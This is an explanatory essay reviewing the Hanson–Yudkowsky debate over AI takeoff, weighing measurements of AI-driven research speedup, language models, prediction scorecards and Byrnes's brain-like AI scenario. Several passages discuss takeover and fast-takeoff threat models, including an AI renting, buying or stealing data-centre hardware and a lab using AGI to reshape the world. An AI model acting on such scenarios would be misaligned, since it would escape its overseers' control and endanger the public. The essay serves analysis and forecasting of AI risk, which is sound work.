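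The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the AI needed to reach the same score.

An AI that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

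This is much closer to the 2008 argument than anything AlphaGo Zero did, because choosing good experiments helps to produce better AI. It still doesn't measure the whole loop, since the trend doesn't show how much of the newer models' skill came from research by older ones. AI is also reaching the experts' results much sooner, but the quality of its final results, regardless of how much computing they took, is improving far more slowly. That quality has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration.

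Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The most successful submissions mostly combined or modified published methods. The lack of inventions may matter less than it seems, because the human experts' submissions contained none either. DeepMind also built AlphaGo Zero largely by combining existing ideas, and it was a large advance.

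One of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments resembles amplification in Go. They made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, and its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53 percent greater total cost. The confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. If the gain is real, developers might be able to train a model to reach the same judgements without the extra thinking, as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network to predict the moves its search would choose, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not test that.

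The tasks also resemble Go in having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The problems were also chosen in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide some evidence about the choice of problems. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent among the researchers themselves. Experts can be wrong about which research will succeed, so this is a better measure of agreement with them than of good judgement.

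Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their trend would imply for existing forecasts, but warned that these were naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development, the probability that better research judgement alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51 to 88 percent. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress would sustain its own acceleration across most of the plausible range for the returns to better researchers if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, this would happen only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget.

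## What language models did to the dispute over architecture and content

The AIs that Jaffe and Sherburn tested are language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, websites and computer code, which people took decades or centuries to produce. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started with the rules of Go and no human games.

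Language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. They depend heavily on human writing, which supports Hanson's view that a capable system needs a great deal of accumulated content. But one fairly simple design, the transformer, can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a good architecture can replace many specialised parts. Language models also need a huge amount of computing power, which was not central to either man's argument in 2008.

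### Content that a machine can absorb quickly

Hanson was right that content matters, but he expected it to take a different form. In the debate he predicted that AIs able to use Cyc's hand-coded facts would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Language models have shown that prediction to be wrong. He also now seems much too confident in having called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence.

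Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person does. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and developers put a lot of work into choosing that text. 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, noted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) that the paper on Google's language model PaLM 2 lists 18 authors for its data section, more than for its architecture section.

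Takeoff speed also depends on how long a new system takes to acquire the content. In 2017 Yudkowsky said his opponents would have to assume that an AI could not quickly learn what people already know. That assumption is now hard to defend for written knowledge, because a new model learns much of it in a single training run. So even if Hanson is right that ability consists mostly of content, that gives little reason to expect slow progress.

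Writing covers only part of what people know, though. 1a3orn's idea of human content also includes the skills of swinging an axe, running a large research team and calming a crying baby, as well as whatever a society stores in its economic and social relationships. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a more recent version of Hanson's argument in the introduction to his interview *Ryan Greenblatt*. He thinks most current progress in AI depends on data from human experts, and that the supply could become a serious bottleneck. If so, a shortage of content would slow AI down most in fields where experts have written little and have to produce new examples.

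### What Yudkowsky and Hanson said later

In a written conversation in September 2021, Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Hanson had not thought something like GPT-3 should exist, because Hanson expected developers to have to train systems on many separate domains. GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued for. He concluded that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis", much as he had said of AlphaGo Zero four years earlier.

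He supported this with an argument he remembered making in the debate. Humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no cortex for designing cars, yet they design cars. 1a3orn searched the debate book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. The nearest passage is an argument that an AI could not do biology research at a human level without a whole mind behind it, which could also learn many other jobs. This is a prediction about the AI's breadth, not about how simple its architecture would be.

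Yudkowsky also described GPT-3 to Ngo as an interaction between huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that adding more layers to such networks would not be enough to produce a true AGI. This makes GPT-3 weaker support for his side than his remark about the axis suggests, because memorised patterns are content. If he was right about how GPT-3 works, its breadth came from content at least as much as from deep insight.

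Ngo agreed that GPT-3 supported Yudkowsky's position over Hanson's. But he also counted it as some evidence against another of Yudkowsky's views, that the ability to reason is closely tied to the pursuit of goals. GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals.

Hanson (2022) opened *Foom update* by arguing that methods for controlling a tool or an institution usually depend on its details, so people have usually waited for concrete examples before working them out. Someone in the year 1000, for example, could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts. This argument is about when to start preparing, and it would apply whether architecture or content matters more. In his 2023 essay, Hanson still thought the conditions for a local foom would rarely coincide, so the success of language models had not persuaded him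 to expect one.

### Scoring the 2008 predictions

1a3orn made the most systematic attempt to score the debate, using the roughly 700-page book that MIRI had published, which covers 2008 to 2013. 1a3orn considered only claims on which strong evidence had since appeared, and asked for each whether a believer in Hanson's view or in Yudkowsky's would have been more surprised by what happened. This is an informal likelihood ratio, without numbers.

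| Claim, stated as Yudkowsky's position | 1a3orn's verdict | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to machine intelligence | Yudkowsky | Hanson had partly conceded this by 2011 |
| AI will arrive before software copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little | Both men were very unsure about timing |
| AIs will not easily exchange learned content | Hanson | Separately trained language models cannot simply merge |
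| Improvements to one AI project will rarely help another | Hanson | Companies keep many recent improvements secret |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Extra hardware is of little use without suitable algorithms |
| Human content matters little compared with the right architecture | Unclear | Depends on whether future AI resembles language models or AlphaGo Zero |
| Simple architectures will generalise very widely | Unclear | Yudkowsky probably did not make this claim in the debate |

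1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a rough tie to a clear win for Hanson. The score depends on whether one counts Hanson's wins on exchanging content and on sharing improvements separately. Both follow largely from the field's convergence on neural networks and then on transformers, so they are not independent evidence.

1a3orn granted that AlphaGo Zero was some evidence for Yudkowsky's view on human content. But DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to get started. StarCraft II is more like the real world than Go is, because players see only part of the map and must track many more kinds of things. GPT-4 was more general than either program and depended even more on human content. 1a3orn therefore leaned slightly towards Hanson, provided that language models are better evidence about future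 general AI than AlphaGo Zero is.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how many insights separated the AI of 2008 from human-level AI. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, or perhaps only one or two important ones, while Hanson expected thousands of small improvements. 1a3orn favoured Hanson on this point, citing a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter objected that the idea behind the transformer was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in how much computing power OpenAI had used. Gundlach and colleagues give that objection some support, since they estimate that the transformer alone supplied most of the gains from better algorithms.

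Some readers thought 1a3orn had been too kind to Hanson. One argued that Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that deep learning could not work at all, because he expected intelligence to require custom engineering for each skill. A later review compared predictions whose outcomes people still dispute years afterwards to astrology. The comparison seems too harsh for the prediction about Cyc, which events tested fairly clearly, but it fits the claims about content and simplicity.

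### Computing power and algorithms

Yudkowsky's weakest predictions were about computing power. In 2008 he estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer of that year, and perhaps on one from 1996. Hanson said less about hardware, but wrote in the later material that AI succeeds when falling costs let people apply old methods more vigorously. 1a3orn sees AlexNet as an example, since it succeeded in 2012 largely because its programmers had written it to run on graphics processors.

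One commenter defended Yudkowsky with a thought experiment. Researchers given modern AI chips in 2008 might eventually have invented the transformer, while researchers given the transformer paper might have got quite far with the computers they already had. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the scale of training, so the paper would have been less useful in 2008 than it was later. An algorithm and the hardware that runs it each make the other more valuable, so it is hard to say that either is much more important.

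Another commenter distinguished training a model from running it. A trained language model can run on a laptop, so thinking may take little computing power even if finding the right parameters takes a lot. Yudkowsky's estimate was for a mind at human level, however, and the models that fitted on laptops in 2023 were much weaker than GPT-4 and did not keep learning as they ran.

The need for computing power makes one version of foom harder, in which an AI on a single machine in a basement becomes far more capable just by finding better algorithms. If those algorithms need a data centre, the AI would have to rent, buy or steal the hardware, which takes time and is easier to notice. This is less of an obstacle for an AI whose developer already owns the data centre.

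### Learning from experience again

Language models gained a breadth that AlphaZero lacked, but lost its ability to discover knowledge for itself. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect AI to regain that ability. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. They argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that can still improve a strong system in mathematics, coding and science, so the next gains would have to come from data that AIs generate by acting and observing the results.

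To show why imitation is limited, they imagine training an AI on the best human reasoning of earlier times. An AI trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on that of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond those ideas by making predictions and testing them against the world. Silver made a similar point at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025, saying that giving an AI existing human knowledge doesn't explain how it could learn to solve problems for itself (Physics World, 2025).

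Silver and Sutton's best example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks every step. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its model developed advanced problem-solving strategies when training gave it the right incentives but did not teach it how to solve the problems.

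AlphaProof and DeepSeek's system both started with human data. AlphaProof had human proofs, and DeepSeek's system was a language model that had learned from human writing before it learned from its own attempts. Both are closer to AlphaGo Master, which began with human games, than to AlphaGo Zero. The thousand-to-one ratio doesn't show that the human proofs were unimportant, because a small amount of good data may be needed for the first successes.

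A computer can check results in mathematics, as it can in Go. For other subjects, Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on an action's consequences instead of a person's opinion of it. A language tutor could learn from its pupils' exam results, and a program designing materials from measurements of their strength. They argue that a system trained to please human judges cannot learn a better strategy that the judges fail to appreciate.

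This would remove one limit on AI's knowledge but not necessarily make learning fast. Exam results take months to arrive, and carbon dioxide levels, which Silver and Sutton suggest as a reward for a climate-research AI, take years to respond. To address this, they propose a world model, a network that predicts an action's results so that an AI can plan without trying everything. An accurate one would give other fields something like the simulator that AlphaGo Zero had for Go. The essay sketches how this could work for health advice but gives no results, so it supports a forecast about the direction of research more than one about takeoff speed.

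### Could a different kind of AI repeat the pattern?

Language models might also be the wrong systems to judge the debate by. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might apply to AI, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become superintelligent but that a different kind of AI will. He expects someone to discover a fairly simple learning algorithm resembling the one in the human cortex. His evidence is that the cortex has a largely uniform structure, that the brain's design fits into a small genome, and that people with brains of this one design invented farming, science and computers. His argument is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 argument from humans and chimpanzees.

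Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would develop as AlphaZero did and attract little attention until it was almost superintelligent. AlphaZero started from random play, so reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but going well past it took little extra effort. A language model instead gets near human ability by imitating people, then has trouble going further.

He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022. He thinks that once the new method was clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. On these estimates, takeoff would be sharp and local even without recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would only shorten the last part of it.

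Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the strongest reply in the comments. He argued that a less efficient version of the algorithm would come first, and that developers would run it on large clusters and combine it with language models. This would give someone a system able to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Takeoff could still be fast, but it would start earlier and involve well-funded companies.

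Greenblatt also questioned how little extra AlphaZero needed. He placed a skilled Go player about 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. If each tenfold increase in computing adds s standard deviations, crossing the gap requires

increase in computing = 10^(5.5/s).

He estimated that s was 2 to 4 for AlphaZero and expected it to be about 1.2 for AI in general around the level of top humans. The last column of the table combines this with Byrnes's guess that training a human-level system would take a thousandth as much computing as training GPT-4.

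| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Increase needed to cross the gap | Total, relative to GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 times | 0.02 |
| 2 | 560 times | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 38 |

In the first two rows, a company could cross the whole gap with less computing than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Greenblatt's figures therefore don't rule out a jump if Byrnes is right about the initial computing requirement. The disagreement depends on whether early, inefficient versions would already be useful enough for companies to run at scale.

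Another commenter argued that early versions of the new method should be useful, because evolution improves brains by small steps and so each innovation behind human intelligence should have been useful when it appeared. Someone answered that engineers copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. Byrnes replied that early versions could be useful but worse than language models at everything they do, so few people would notice them. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that if this comparison holds, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new method overtook them, which is very different from a superintelligence appearing in an otherwise ordinary world.

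Greenblatt's account fits the history of Go better, because AlphaGo Zero crossed the human range in hours only after decades of weaker programs, including an earlier AlphaGo that relied on imitating human play.

Byrnes gave no argument for his low expectations of language models, and some evidence now counts against his view. He expected such models to remain ordinary research tools, but Jaffe and Sherburn have since found one that chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof had already gone beyond the human proofs it started from and solved new problems. Systems that start from human examples are therefore not strictly limited to existing human knowledge, at least where a computer can check the answer.

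### Whether gains stay with one project

Byrnes's scenario depends on a small group keeping its discovery to itself, but so far language models have mostly developed as Hanson expected. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts, and so would in effect think in different languages. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible styles and then converge, which makes sharing easier. AI did converge, and as 1a3orn points out, a real improvement to the transformer now helps with speech, images and text. Developers also routinely build new systems on networks trained by others.

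Several commenters were inclined to agree with Yudkowsky that AI systems can't easily exchange learned content. Developers usually train each new language model from scratch and discard the old one, and there is no simple way to combine what two separately trained models have learned. Averaging the parameters of two networks can combine their skills, but generally only if they shared the early part of their training. Others replied that hobbyists were already improving small open models by training them on text from GPT-4. This kind of copying is enough to count against a local takeoff, because a rival who trains a model on the leader's output catches up even if the two models are internally incompatible.

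AI companies may be sharing their methods less often. Greenblatt noted in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* that companies had kept much of their algorithmic progress since GPT-3 to themselves, although DeepSeek had published a detailed account of one of its models. Hanson's view allows for some secrecy, as long as rivals can find similar methods or imitate the results before the leader gets too far ahead.

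The faster the leader improves, the smaller the gap must be for a rival to respond in time. A rival three months behind could respond if the leader took three years to go from human level to overwhelming ability, but not if it took a week. Kokotajlo estimated that GPT-3 was a year or two ahead of other companies' models, a lead far longer than the weeks or hours that Yudkowsky's foom would take. Other companies still caught up, because OpenAI could not use GPT-3 to speed up its own research enough to stay ahead.

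By 2021 Yudkowsky himself did not expect a long monopoly on AGI. He told Ngo that in the best case only a very few groups would have it for three months to two years before it spread to too many others. He thought that would be long enough for one of them to take an action that completely changed the world's situation. A close race between companies is good evidence against a lasting lead in ordinary research, but it would not protect a company from a rival's system that could make such a change within a few months.
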